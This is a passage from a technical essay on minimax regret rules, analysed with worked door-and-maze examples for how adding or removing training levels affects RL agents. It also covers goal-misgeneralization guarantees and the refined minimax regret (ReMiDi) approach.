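Their example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The following numbers fit their conditions. Each day of play is worth 4. If the exam is hard, studying on both days is worth 11 and never studying subtracts 6. If it is easy, studying makes no difference. She has to pick one plan and cannot choose by tossing a coin.

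| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, day 1 | Day 2, lost plan dropped | Day 2, lost plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 11 | 0 | 8 | | |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, so she plays. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the menu, the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 11 to 4. Her largest regret is now 4 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she abandons her plan and plays again, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam. If she keeps the option in the menu, her largest regret is still 7 if she studies and 9 if she plays, so she studies as planned.

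Foresight doesn't fully solve the problem. A student who knows that she will drop the lost plan tomorrow foresees that she won't study then. That leaves her with studying on both days or playing on both, and she picks studying. Her largest regret is then 8, worse than the 7 she could have had if she trusted herself to follow through.

Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot happen if the menu for measuring regret stays fixed and the decision maker learns nothing new. Each plan's regret then stays the same, so the best plan at the start is still the best of those that remain. If the decision maker does learn something, keeping lost options on the menu is not always enough to prevent reversals, and the beliefs must meet further conditions.

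They also give a pair of decision problems in which the same two plans remain after the first step. One pays 1 or 2 depending on the state, and the other pays 2.1 or 1. The first step rules out a plan paying 3 or 0 in the first problem, and a plan paying 0 or 3 in the second. Before the first step, minimax regret favours the 2.1-or-1 plan in the first problem and the 1-or-2 plan in the second. Someone who later considers only the remaining plans has to choose the same one in both problems, and so must abandon the original plan in one of them.

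Someone who uses minimax regret and ignores past options can fall into a money pump, a series of trades that returns them to where they started with less money. There are respectable reasons to ignore past options, since consequentialists in decision theory hold that it is irrational to care about opportunities that have gone, and a shorter menu is easier to search. But suppose three tickets pay out according to which of three states occurs. The first pays 2, 1 and 0, the second 0, 2 and 1, and the third 1, 0 and 2. If only the first two are compared, the first has a largest regret of 1 and the second a largest regret of 2, so minimax regret picks the first. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Someone who compares only the ticket in hand with the one on offer will therefore pay a small fee for each swap and hold the original ticket again after three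 swaps. If all three tickets stay in the menu, each has a largest regret of 2, so no swap is worth a fee.

A trained agent normally avoids both traps because it does not recalculate regret during an episode. Training measures regret over the whole episode, against the best return available from the start, and the agent then follows the policy it learned. The problem could return if designers retrained the agent on episodes that begin partway through. On levels that start on the student's second day, the student can no longer study on both days, so the benchmark is lower and training favours playing.

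### An agent trained once

The money pump and the student's change of plan both require someone who chooses again from a changed menu. An agent trained once and then deployed never makes that second choice, and no one could tell from its behaviour alone that its designers used a menu-dependent rule. Manski's reply is strongest for such an agent. Designers would see the inconsistency only if they trained a second agent with different options and found that it behaved differently in situations where it needed only the old options.

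Steering can happen in a single training run if the menu is badly chosen, so it doesn't depend on repeated choice. Respecting the actual menu doesn't prevent this, because the actual menu is the one that was steered. The dispute over the yardstick doesn't depend on repetition either, since it concerns what the agent should aim for.

A change of menu after deployment causes a further problem, even if the agent never chooses again. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare pairs of possible outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts, to learn how people weigh the system's goals. Participants compared about 40 pairs each on average, with outcomes described by six measures such as the years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list.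 The researchers wanted weights for these measures that would remain useful as the set of achievable outcomes changed, as it can when donor supply, the patient population or clinical practice changes.

An established alternative is to ask the person questions until some achievable outcome has a small maximum regret, whatever their exact weights are. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a regret bound for one set of achievable outcomes generally does not transfer to another. An outcome that is nearly the best in the first set may be far from the best in the second.

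They also show how to avoid the problem, which is to measure regret over a fixed set of hypothetical outcomes. Treat the weights and the outcomes as lists of non-negative numbers, scaled so that each list has length 1. Let $u$ be the person's true weights and $\hat{u}$ the estimate. The best hypothetical outcome for this person is then $u$ itself, with a score of 1, and choosing $\hat{u}$ instead gives a regret of

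$$1 - \hat{u} \cdot u = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert^2.$$

A small maximum regret now guarantees that the estimated weights are close to the true ones, and the weights can be applied to any list of achievable outcomes. The benchmark stays the same while the available options change, as it does with the student's fixed menu.

Regret guarantees for trained agents have the same weakness. Designers who train an agent with only doors A and B can promise that if it goes through A, it will never fall more than 4 short of the best result. If someone unlocks C after deployment, the agent's returns stay the same, but it can now fall 6 short. A guarantee about returns, such as never getting less than 4, would still hold.

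## What adding or removing a level can and cannot change

Unlocking door C changed the choice between A and B because it raised the benchmark on level 2. Adding a level while the policy class stays fixed cannot change the benchmark on any existing level, so every regret on those levels stays the same. Each policy gains one new regret, which changes its maximum regret only if it is larger than all the others.

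Write $M(p)$ for the largest regret of policy $p$ over the old levels and $r(p)$ for its regret on the new level. Its largest regret over the enlarged level space is

$$M'(p) = \max\{M(p),\, r(p)\}.$$

A new level can therefore raise a policy's largest regret but never lower it. The examples below start from the three doors with C unlocked. Unless stated otherwise, the agent must commit to one door.

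| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Regret on level 1 | Regret on level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks B. Call B's largest regret, 5, the minimax value $v$.

### Four results on added levels

Adding a duplicate of an existing level changes nothing, because every policy has the same regret on the copy as on the original, and so the same maximum regret as before.

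Adding or removing a level where all policies earn the same return also changes nothing. The benchmark equals that shared return, so every policy's regret on the level is zero. An example is a room where the exits are sealed and all three doors return 0.

If the chosen policy's regret on the new level is at most $v$, it stays optimal, because its largest regret is still $v$ and no other policy's has fallen. Suppose the new level returns 9 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. B is the worst door there, but its regret is only 3, so the rule still picks it. Such a level can break a tie between policies whose largest regret was $v$, but it cannot create one, because any policy above $v$ stays above it.

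If policies A and B earn the same return on the new level, adding it can make them tie but cannot reverse their ranking. They have the same regret $r$ there, so if $M(B) < M(A)$, then $\max\{M(B), r\} \le \max\{M(A), r\}$. For example, if A and B earn 0 on the new level and C earns 7, A and B both have a regret of 7 there, and they tie.

A level can move the choice from B to A only if A and B get different returns on it and B does badly enough. Returns of 8, 0 and 8 suffice.

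| Returns of A, B, C on the new level | Regrets there | New largest regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 10 | B |
| 9, 6, 9 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 5, 10 | B |
| 0, 0, 7 | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 10 | A or B |
| 8, 0, 8 | 0, 8, 0 | 6, 8, 10 | A |

In the last row, the designer has added a level where B scores 8 less than A, which is an ordinary reason to prefer A. The switch does not violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because that condition restricts the effect of adding options, not levels.

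The menu still matters when a level is added, because a door the agent doesn't choose can set the benchmark on that level. With C locked, both remaining doors return 0 on the level in the third row, so adding it has no effect. With C unlocked, adding it makes A and B tie. If C returned 11 there instead of 7, A and B would both have a largest regret of 11 and the rule would pick C. So a level that cannot reverse the ranking of two policies can still make the rule pick a third.

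All four results also hold for randomised policies. If the agent can randomise, an optimal mixture stays optimal after a level is added exactly when its expected regret on that level is at most $v$. The best mixture on the original two levels goes through A with probability $1/3$ and through B otherwise, and $v$ is $10/3$. On the 9, 6, 9 level this mixture has an expected regret of 2, so it stays optimal. On the 0, 0, 7 level its expected regret is 7, so it is no longer optimal, because moving a little weight to C lowers that regret while keeping the regrets on the old levels close to $10/3$.

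The new best mixture goes through A with probability $10/17$ and through C with probability $7/17$. Its largest expected regret is $70/17$, or about 4.1. No mixture does better, because if the adversary plays level 1 with probability $7/17$ and the new level otherwise, A and C each have an expected regret of $70/17$ and B has $105/17$. B is no longer in the mixture, even though it still ties with A as a single policy. A combines better with C than B does because A has no regret on level 1, where C does worst.

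### Average return and maximin return

Duplicate levels do affect the average. With levels 1 and 2 weighted equally, A has the highest average return. If the designer adds a copy of level 2, the averages become 6 for A, 7 for B and about 6.7 for C, so the choice changes from A to B. A level generator can cause the same shift by accident if it produces many near-copies of one kind of maze.

This is the best-known objection to treating unknown states as equally likely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the objection would rule out every plausible rule, because all of them are sensitive to how we divide up the states. His proof begins with two options whose payoffs in two states are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie by symmetry. If splitting the second state into duplicates makes no difference, then (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) also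 tie. The proof then adds a third option, (2, 2, 1), which ties with (1, 2, 2) because it has the same payoffs in a different order. If adding this option cannot break the tie between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and ties are transitive, then (2, 2, 1) must also tie with (2, 1, 1). But (2, 2, 1) is better in the second state and equal in the others, so a sensible rule should prefer it.

Minimax regret produces that last tie because all three options have a largest regret of 1. A designer could break the tie in favour of the better option, but then (1, 2, 2) would tie with two options even though one of them beats the other. This seems a smaller problem than having to decide how many times each kind of level should count.

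Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related difference between training to maximize average return and training to minimize maximum regret. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training mix, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Their guarantee for minimax regret does not depend on that fraction. If the agent can observe which level it is on, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels from the level space. Under the ideal rule, extra copies of a distinguishing level therefore have no effect.

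Duplicates don't affect maximin return either. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) includes this among nine properties that together single out the maximin rule, even with infinitely many states. But the sealed room gives all three doors a worst return of 0, so maximin return, which picked B before, now ranks them equally. The same happened at the fork when walls sealed off the cheese.

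Puppe and Schlag give a business example that works the same way. A firm makes a product at a cost of 1 and can charge a whole number from 0 to 4, without knowing what its rival will charge. Its only customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. If the rival charges 0 or 1, the firm can at best break even, which it does at any price from 1 to 4. Those four prices therefore tie under maximin return, while the minimax regret price is 3. If the firm could rule out rival prices of 0 and 1, the maximin return price would be 2.

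Mosquera and colleagues defend maximin return as a rule that avoids disasters but need not find the best option. That defence is weak for a sealed room, where nothing the agent does makes any difference. A different problem arises if the room is almost sealed, so that A and C return 0.1 there and B returns 0. Maximin return then switches from B to A for a gain of 0.1, although A's worst return on the old levels is 4 and B's is 5. B's regret in this room is 0.1, and the minimax regret choice stays the same.

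Anderson and Zachary (2022) raise the same problem for energy planning in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. The cost of hydrogen infrastructure could decide how much generating capacity a maximin planner builds, although the two have little to do with each other. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-cost rule. The advantage is small, and random costs don't resemble any particular task.

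### Removing a level

Removing a level can lower the largest regret of some policies and so change which policy is chosen. If the agent can randomise, a designer can use the least favourable distribution to identify which levels are safe to remove.

Removing a level does not change the minimax regret $v$ if some least favourable distribution $\lambda$ gives that level no weight. The policies and the remaining levels stay the same, so each policy's expected regret against $\lambda$ is still at least $v$. A policy's largest regret is at least its average, so no policy's largest regret can be below $v$. The old optimal policy has a regret of at most $v$ on every remaining level, so it is still optimal.

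Conversely, suppose removing a level leaves the value at $v$. A least favourable distribution for the remaining levels still gives every policy an expected regret of at least $v$ when we add the level back with zero weight, so it is also least favourable for the full set. We can therefore call a level irrelevant if some least favourable distribution gives it no weight or, equivalently, if removing it leaves the minimax value unchanged.

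Whether a level is irrelevant depends on which other levels are present. The adversary plays level 2 with probability $5/9$ when only the original two levels exist, but never plays it once the 0, 0, 7 level is available, so level 2 becomes irrelevant. If the designer duplicates a level that the adversary needs, each copy is irrelevant while the other remains, but removing both would change the value.

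Sometimes almost every level is irrelevant. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) analyses a choice between two treatments whose success rates could each be anything from 0 to 1, after a trial of the second treatment only. A minimax regret rule gives the second treatment with probability equal to its success rate in the trial, and the rule's largest regret is $1/4$. In equilibrium, Nature uses only two of the infinitely many possible states, with equal probability. The second treatment works half the time in both states, while the first never works in one and always works in the other.

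Removing all the other states leaves this rule optimal, but it also makes a much worse rule optimal. Ignoring the trial and tossing a coin gives a regret of $1/4$ in each of the two remaining states, the same as the rule that uses the data. In the full problem, the coin toss has a regret of $1/2$ if the first treatment never works and the second always does. That state is irrelevant by the definition above, yet it rules out the coin toss. A designer who kept only the levels that the adversary plays in equilibrium could lose this protection against bad rules.

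The result on removal can fail for an agent that has to commit to a single policy. Suppose the left door returns 6 on one level and 0 on another, the right door returns 0 and 6, and the middle door returns 3 on both. On a third level, the left and right doors return 7 and the middle door returns 0. An agent that can randomise tosses a coin between left and right. Its expected regret is 3 on the first two levels and 0 on the third, so the adversary never needs the third level. But an agent that has to commit picks left or right, with a largest regret of 6, because the middle door has a regret of 7 on the third level. Without that level, it would pick the middle door, with a largest regret of 3.

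Anderson and Zachary give an extreme case in which a planner decides which of three projects to carry out under five scenarios. The minimax-regret choice is to do none of them, with a largest regret of 9, but removing any one of the five scenarios changes the choice. In one scenario, doing nothing has a regret of only 6, but carrying out the first two projects has a regret above 6, which happens in no other scenario. Without that scenario, the planner chooses those two projects. For a single committed choice, checking only where the chosen policy does worst therefore doesn't show which scenarios can be removed without changing the choice.

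They also prove a limit on how many scenarios can matter. If the options form a convex set described by $n$ numbers, the regrets are suitably well-behaved and the solutions are unique, then some set of at most $n+1$ scenarios gives the same choice as the full set. Mixtures of $k$ policies form a convex set with $n = k-1$, so $k$ levels are enough. This limit is useful for three doors but of little use for a neural network that could end up with any of a vast number of policies.

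When the decision is a single number, two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax regret answer. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examined how Britain's grid operator decided how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Of the 19 scenarios considered, two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. Giving them probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32 makes the same capacity the cheapest on average. Since both scenarios have the largest regret at that capacity, those probabilities are also a least favourable distribution.

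The operator left out a government scenario to keep its advice independent. This made no difference to the minimax regret answer, but it would have moved the answer based on an equal-weight average of the five main scenarios from 47.7 to 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary considers that difference insignificant here, because the scenarios happened to be fairly evenly spaced. He is more concerned about the two extreme scenarios, since the answer depends on how the operator defines them and whether it includes them.

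Britain still uses minimax regret, now with fewer scenarios. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the operator added 0.4 gigawatts to the minimax regret result for 2027–28 partly because the set of scenarios is sparser. The addition keeps supply about as secure as in earlier recommendations. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) had supported a new adjustment of the same size the year before.

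A natural reason to remove a training level is that it looks impossible. Removing an impossible level is harmless, since every policy has zero regret there. But checking exactly whether a level is possible is often intractable, so *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a method that gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. Levels that are possible but unsolved also score zero, and regret may be highest on those levels.

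### Levels with different scales of return

Minimax regret treats a regret of 5 as equally bad on every level. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms behind the rule support this only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. They consider a firm that can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. The symmetry axiom normally requires a rule to treat states alike. But the firm cannot earn a boom payoff such as 20 in a recession, so the axiom cannot establish that equal regrets are equally bad in the two states.

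A rule that applies minimax regret only to recessions therefore satisfies all the same axioms, and so does one that applies it only to booms. Suppose one plan earns 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another earns 1 and 10. Ordinary minimax regret picks the first plan, because its largest regret is 1 and the second plan's is 10. The rule that ignores booms picks the second plan, which the axioms also allow.

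In the mouse maze, the ranges overlap on all levels that the mouse can solve, because it can also fail on any of them and earn 0. A training set that combines tasks with separate reward scales may lack this overlap. Even when the ranges overlap, the designer's choice of scale can determine whether a new level changes the choice. Adding the level with returns of 9, 6 and 9 leaves B as the choice, but if the designer triples the rewards there, B's regret rises to 9 and the rule picks A. Adding a constant to every return on the level would have no effect.

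### Steering a choice by withholding information

Someone who controls what a decision maker knows can also control which states they have to consider. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, studies a researcher who chooses what data to disclose to a policymaker but cannot lie. The policymaker considers every state that fits the disclosed data and, in the main model, follows maximin return. Withholding data leaves more states possible, which is like adding levels.

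In Rosenthal's example, the full data show an average outcome of 0.25 without a treatment and 0.125 with it, so the policymaker doesn't treat. If the researcher withholds only the outcomes in one group of untreated patients, the average with treatment is still known to be 0.125, but the average without it could be as low as 0. Under maximin return, the policymaker now treats, even though treatment has the lower average outcome.

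This attempt would fail under minimax regret. Because some outcomes are hidden, the average without treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The largest regret from treating is $0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375$, and the largest regret from not treating is 0.125, so a policymaker who must choose one or the other still doesn't treat.

Rosenthal proves that the researcher can get a maximin policymaker to choose any option, whatever the truth, exactly when all options have the same worst possible payoff. The sealed room gives the three doors the same worst possible payoff. In such cases, the researcher never needs to hide more than one dimension of the data.

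For minimax regret, the answer depends on whether the policymaker can randomise. If the policymaker cannot, a researcher in Rosenthal's treatment models can make any treatment an optimal choice by disclosing nothing. Each treatment might then have the worst possible outcome while another has the best, so all have the same maximum regret. The researcher still relies on the policymaker to break the tie in favour of the treatment the researcher prefers.

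A policymaker who can randomise can do better by choosing evenly among $k$ treatments, which limits the largest regret to $(k-1)/k$ of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose the researcher's favourite treatment has the worst outcome and all the others have the best. No truthful disclosure can rule out the actual state, so the favourite's largest regret is the whole gap, and the policymaker won't choose it.

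This limits steering but does not prevent it. In the example with the hidden group, a policymaker who can randomise would treat with probability $1/4$ under minimax regret, but would never treat with the full data. Rosenthal notes that real policymakers do not usually randomise over policies, but a reinforcement learning agent can easily do so.

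## Why it matters whether the agent can tell the levels apart

The room looks the same on every level, so the agent has to use the same door, or the same mixture of doors A, B and C, on all of them. Suppose a sign by the entrance showed the level number. With C locked, the agent could go through A on level 1 and B on level 2 and earn the benchmark return both times. Its regret would then be zero on both levels, and most of the effects described so far would disappear.

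### When the agent sees the level

The favourable case assumes that the agent observes which level it is on before it acts, and that what it does on one level doesn't limit what it can do on another.

Some policy is then optimal on every level. The second assumption guarantees that the policy class contains a policy that combines a highest-return behaviour for each level, and the first lets the agent carry it out. This policy matches the benchmark on every level, so its maximum regret is zero. Because regret cannot be negative, the minimax regret policies are exactly those that match the benchmark on every level.

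If the designer adds a level, an optimal policy must earn the benchmark there as well as on the old levels. The agent can do this without giving up any return on the old levels, so its optimal behaviour on them stays the same. For example, adding the level with returns of 8, 0 and 8 moved an agent without the sign from B to A. An agent with the sign goes through A or C on that level and behaves as before on the other two.

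If the agent can tell the levels apart, adding a policy changes its behavior only on levels where the new policy is better. Unlocking C gives a return of 10 on level 2, where the best return was 8, so the agent switches to C there. On level 1, C returns 0 and the agent still goes through A. The switch on level 2 doesn't violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the agent switches to the newly added door.

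The axiom holds in general under these assumptions, provided they still hold for the enlarged policy class. If an old policy is still optimal after the addition, it reaches the new benchmark on every level, so no benchmark has risen and exactly the same old policies have zero regret as before. If no old policy is still optimal, the rule picks only new ones. The axiom permits both outcomes.

Levels can also look alike without causing trouble. In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) study an agent that sees only part of its situation but knows how likely each hidden state is. They prove that the missing information does not hurt the agent's performance exactly when some action is optimal in every state that fits its observations. Two mazes that differ only in a wall the mouse never needs to pass can therefore look the same without harm.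 But a new option can break this condition if it is the best action in one of the look-alike states and a bad one in another.

### Networks of limited capacity

A neural network can observe the level and still violate the second assumption. It uses the same weights on every level, so an adjustment that improves its behaviour in one maze can make it worse in another. In an extreme case, the network is too small to make its choice of door depend on the sign. Its policy class is then A, B and C, as if there were no sign, and unlocking C switches its choice from A to B.

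A larger network may be able to learn the best route through any one maze in a set of a million, but not through all of them at once. The benchmark on each maze comes from a policy that does well on that maze, while the agent must use one policy for the whole set. Because the network's capacity is limited, getting better at some mazes can make the agent worse at others, much as the best door in one level can be a bad choice in another when the agent can't tell which level it is in.

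The mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments observes the whole grid, including the walls, the cheese and its own position, which satisfies the first assumption. Whether the network comes close enough to satisfying the second is an empirical question, and some of the trained mice had blind spots, meaning cheese positions where they failed.

### The guarantee against goal misgeneralization

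Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the favourable case to compare training objectives. Under their stricter definition of a distinguishing level, a level is $K$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $K$ short of the best return under the intended goal. Such levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mix and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment mix. On all other levels, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

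When $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can still come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training. Their first theorem shows that such a policy can also fall more than $\beta K$ short in deployment. The proof constructs a policy that follows a proxy-optimal behaviour losing more than $K$ on each $K$-distinguishing level, and any proxy-optimal behaviour on every other level, where it loses nothing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so in training the policy loses at most 1 on the fraction $\alpha$ of levels that are $K$-distinguishing, and its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment these levels make up a fraction $\beta$, and it loses more than $K$ on each.

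With $\alpha = 0.01$, $K = 0.4$ and deployment only on distinguishing levels, a policy within 0.01 of optimal in training can lose more than 0.4 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training may still find a better one, depending on which policies the network learns most easily.

The second theorem is the matching guarantee for minimax regret, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in deployment. To prove it, write $R(p,\Lambda)$ for the expected regret of policy $p$ on a mix of levels $\Lambda$, $\Lambda_D$ for the deployment mix and $v$ for the minimax regret. Then

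$$R(p,\Lambda_D) \le \max_{\Lambda} R(p,\Lambda) \le v + \varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, the second because $p$ is nearly optimal, and the last because $v$ is zero when the agent sees the level. Since one policy earns the benchmark on every level, the average benchmark on $\Lambda_D$ is also the best average return there. The expected regret of $p$ is therefore the gap between its average return and the best one, so that gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

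This argument depends on the level space but not on the fraction $\alpha$, because its first step fails if the adversary could not have chosen the deployment mix.

Conversely, if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix, then its expected regret on every mix is at most $\varepsilon$, and so is its largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a policy robust to every possible shift in the levels is looking for an approximate minimax regret policy, whatever method they use to find it.

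The adversary doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the adversary's mix, and that mix is within $\delta$ of the worst one for the policy. Some policy has zero regret on the adversary's mix, so the agent's expected regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on that mix and at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ on any other. This bound is weak if the adversary misses the distinguishing levels. If the mouse loses 0.4 on those levels and the adversary plays only mazes with the cheese in the corner, $\delta$ is 0.4.

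Maximin return offers no such protection, even to an agent that sees every level. A fourth theorem shows that a maximin policy need not earn more on any level than the lowest benchmark in the level space, unless every policy does. If the level space includes a sealed maze, that benchmark is 0, so a policy that ignores the cheese on every level is an optimal maximin policy.

### Irreducible regret

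When the agent cannot tell the levels apart, the minimax regret $v$ may be above zero and the proof of the second theorem no longer works. Irreducible regret measures the problem. For a mix $\Lambda$ it is

$$I(\Lambda) = \min_{q \in P} R(q,\Lambda),$$

the lowest expected regret that any policy in the class can achieve on that mix.

Meng and colleagues give an exact formula for a choice between two actions. Take the average size of the advantage that one action has over the other, subtract the size of the average advantage, and halve the result. With C locked, A beats B by 5 on level 1 and loses to it by 4 on level 2. If level 1 has probability $\lambda$, the formula gives

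$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(5\lambda + 4(1-\lambda) - \big|5\lambda - 4(1-\lambda)\big|\Big) = \min\{5\lambda,\ 4(1-\lambda)\}.$$

The irreducible regret is zero when the agent is sure of the level. It is highest at $\lambda = 4/9$, the adversary's equilibrium weight in the three-door example, where it equals that example's minimax regret, $20/9$. In general, when the agent can randomise and the game has an equilibrium, the least favourable distribution is the mix with the highest irreducible regret, which equals $v$.

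A third theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues extends the guarantee to hidden levels. It relies on the irreducible regret gap of the deployment mix,

$$g(\Lambda_D) = v - I(\Lambda_D).$$

A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ is within $\varepsilon + g(\Lambda_D)$ of the best average return in deployment. Write $U^*(\Lambda)$ for the best average return that a single policy can earn on a mix, and $U(p,\Lambda)$ for the average return of $p$. Irreducible regret is the average benchmark minus $U^*(\Lambda)$, so the regret of $p$ splits into two parts:

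$$R(p,\Lambda) = \big[U^*(\Lambda) - U(p,\Lambda)\big] + I(\Lambda).$$

The bracket is what $p$ loses by not being the best policy for the mix, and the other term, $I(\Lambda_D)$, is what every policy loses. As before, $R(p,\Lambda_D)$ is at most $v + \varepsilon$, so subtracting $I(\Lambda_D)$ shows that the bracket is at most $\varepsilon + g(\Lambda_D)$.

The three-door example shows that the bound can be exact. With C unlocked and no sign, $v$ is $10/3$. If the agent meets only level 1 in deployment, the irreducible regret is zero and the gap is $10/3$. The best return is 10, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least $20/3$. The equilibrium policy goes through A a third of the time and earns exactly $20/3$. If deployment matches the adversary's mix of $4/9$ and $5/9$, the gap is zero and the policy is the best available.

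With C locked, the guarantee for level 1 was 7.78, so unlocking C lowers it by 1.11, even though the agent never uses C and C is worthless on level 1. Adding levels can also weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it. A new level can raise $v$ but not lower it, and if the level doesn't occur in deployment, $I(\Lambda_D)$ does not change.

The proof holds for any subset of policies, so it covers networks of limited capacity as well as agents that can't tell the levels apart. For a small network, irreducible regret comes from having to use the same weights on every level.

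### How two extra levels can readmit the proxy policy

Suppose the mouse is in a maze that it can recognise, where going to the cheese returns 0.4 and going to the corner returns 0. The proxy policy goes to the corner, so its regret there is 0.4. If the level space contains only this maze and mazes with the cheese in the corner, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so minimax regret rules out the proxy policy.

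We now add two forks as levels, which look different from the maze but identical to each other. On one, going left returns 1 and going right returns 0, and on the other the returns are reversed. A mouse that goes left with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $1-q$ on the first level and $q$ on the second. The larger of these is at least 0.5, and the mouse can achieve 0.5 by tossing a coin.

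| Policy | Regret in the maze | Regret if left pays | Regret if right pays | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese, toss a coin at the fork | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the corner, toss a coin at the fork | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both policies now minimize the largest regret, so the rule accepts the proxy policy again. This happens even if the forks never occur in deployment. If the mouse meets only the maze, the irreducible regret gap is 0.5. The best return is 0.4, so even a return of zero satisfies a guarantee to come within 0.5 of it.

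The two policies act the same way at the forks, so adding the forks could make them tie but could not rank the proxy policy higher. A tie is still enough to cause a problem in training. The adversary can hold the mouse's regret at 0.5 by playing each fork half the time. It would include the maze only if the mouse's regret there were at least 0.5, but that regret cannot exceed 0.4. At equilibrium the mouse therefore gets no training in the maze, and its behavior there depends on chance or earlier training.

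The reward for the correct turn at the fork determines how much misbehaviour the rule allows elsewhere. If that reward is 0.7 instead of 1, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0.35. A mouse that always goes to the corner exceeds this limit, but one that goes to the cheese one time in eight has a regret of exactly 0.35 in the maze, so the rule allows it.

Adding an action can have the same effect as adding levels. Suppose the forks were in the level space from the start, but the mouse couldn't enter either branch. Every policy would earn 0 there, so the forks would have no effect. If the designer then lets the mouse turn left or right, the largest regret rises from 0 to 0.5, and going to the corner becomes acceptable in a maze that the mouse can recognise. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't rule this out, because every policy the rule now picks is new: it uses the new turns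 at the fork. The axiom applies only to whole policies, so the agent's behaviour on one level can change without violating it.

### Refining minimax regret

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term "regret stagnation" for when an adversary keeps playing levels where the agent has nothing left to learn, and illustrates it with a set of T-shaped and ordinary mazes. In a T-maze, the agent earns 1 if it turns the right way and −1 otherwise, but it cannot see which way is right. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret there is at most 0.9. An ideal adversary therefore plays only T-mazes, and an agent that cannot solve any ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret.

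Their fix is to apply the rule repeatedly. The first round is ordinary minimax regret. In the second, the adversary may choose only levels that it did not play in the first. The agent must keep its first-round behaviour after any history of observations and actions that could have occurred in the first round, but may choose freely after any other. Later rounds work the same way until the adversary has played every level in some round. The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

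Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves the agent's regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds, because the agent acts as before on those levels. They also prove that no round raises the agent's largest regret on the other levels, because the agent could always keep its old policy, so an optimal new policy cannot be worse. The final policy therefore still satisfies ordinary minimax regret.

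The name comes from another of their results. After every history that can occur, the final policy acts as if it maximised expected return under some belief about which level it is on, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule. These beliefs come from the adversaries' mixes of levels, so they may not match how often levels occur in deployment.

A simpler repair would apply minimax regret again after every observation, but this can greatly increase overall regret. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is on, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average, for a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and minimax regret ignores how likely each one is, so an agent that recalculates regret at that point tosses a coin and has a regret of $100. The more complex repair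 avoids this because it never changes behaviour that an earlier round has settled.

### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, carries out these rounds as follows:

1. Train a policy and an adversary on the full level space until neither can gain by changing, and store both.
2. Start a new policy and a new adversary.
3. Draw a level from the new adversary and let the agent play it. The agent follows its stored behaviour for as long as its history could have occurred in an earlier round, and the new policy after that.
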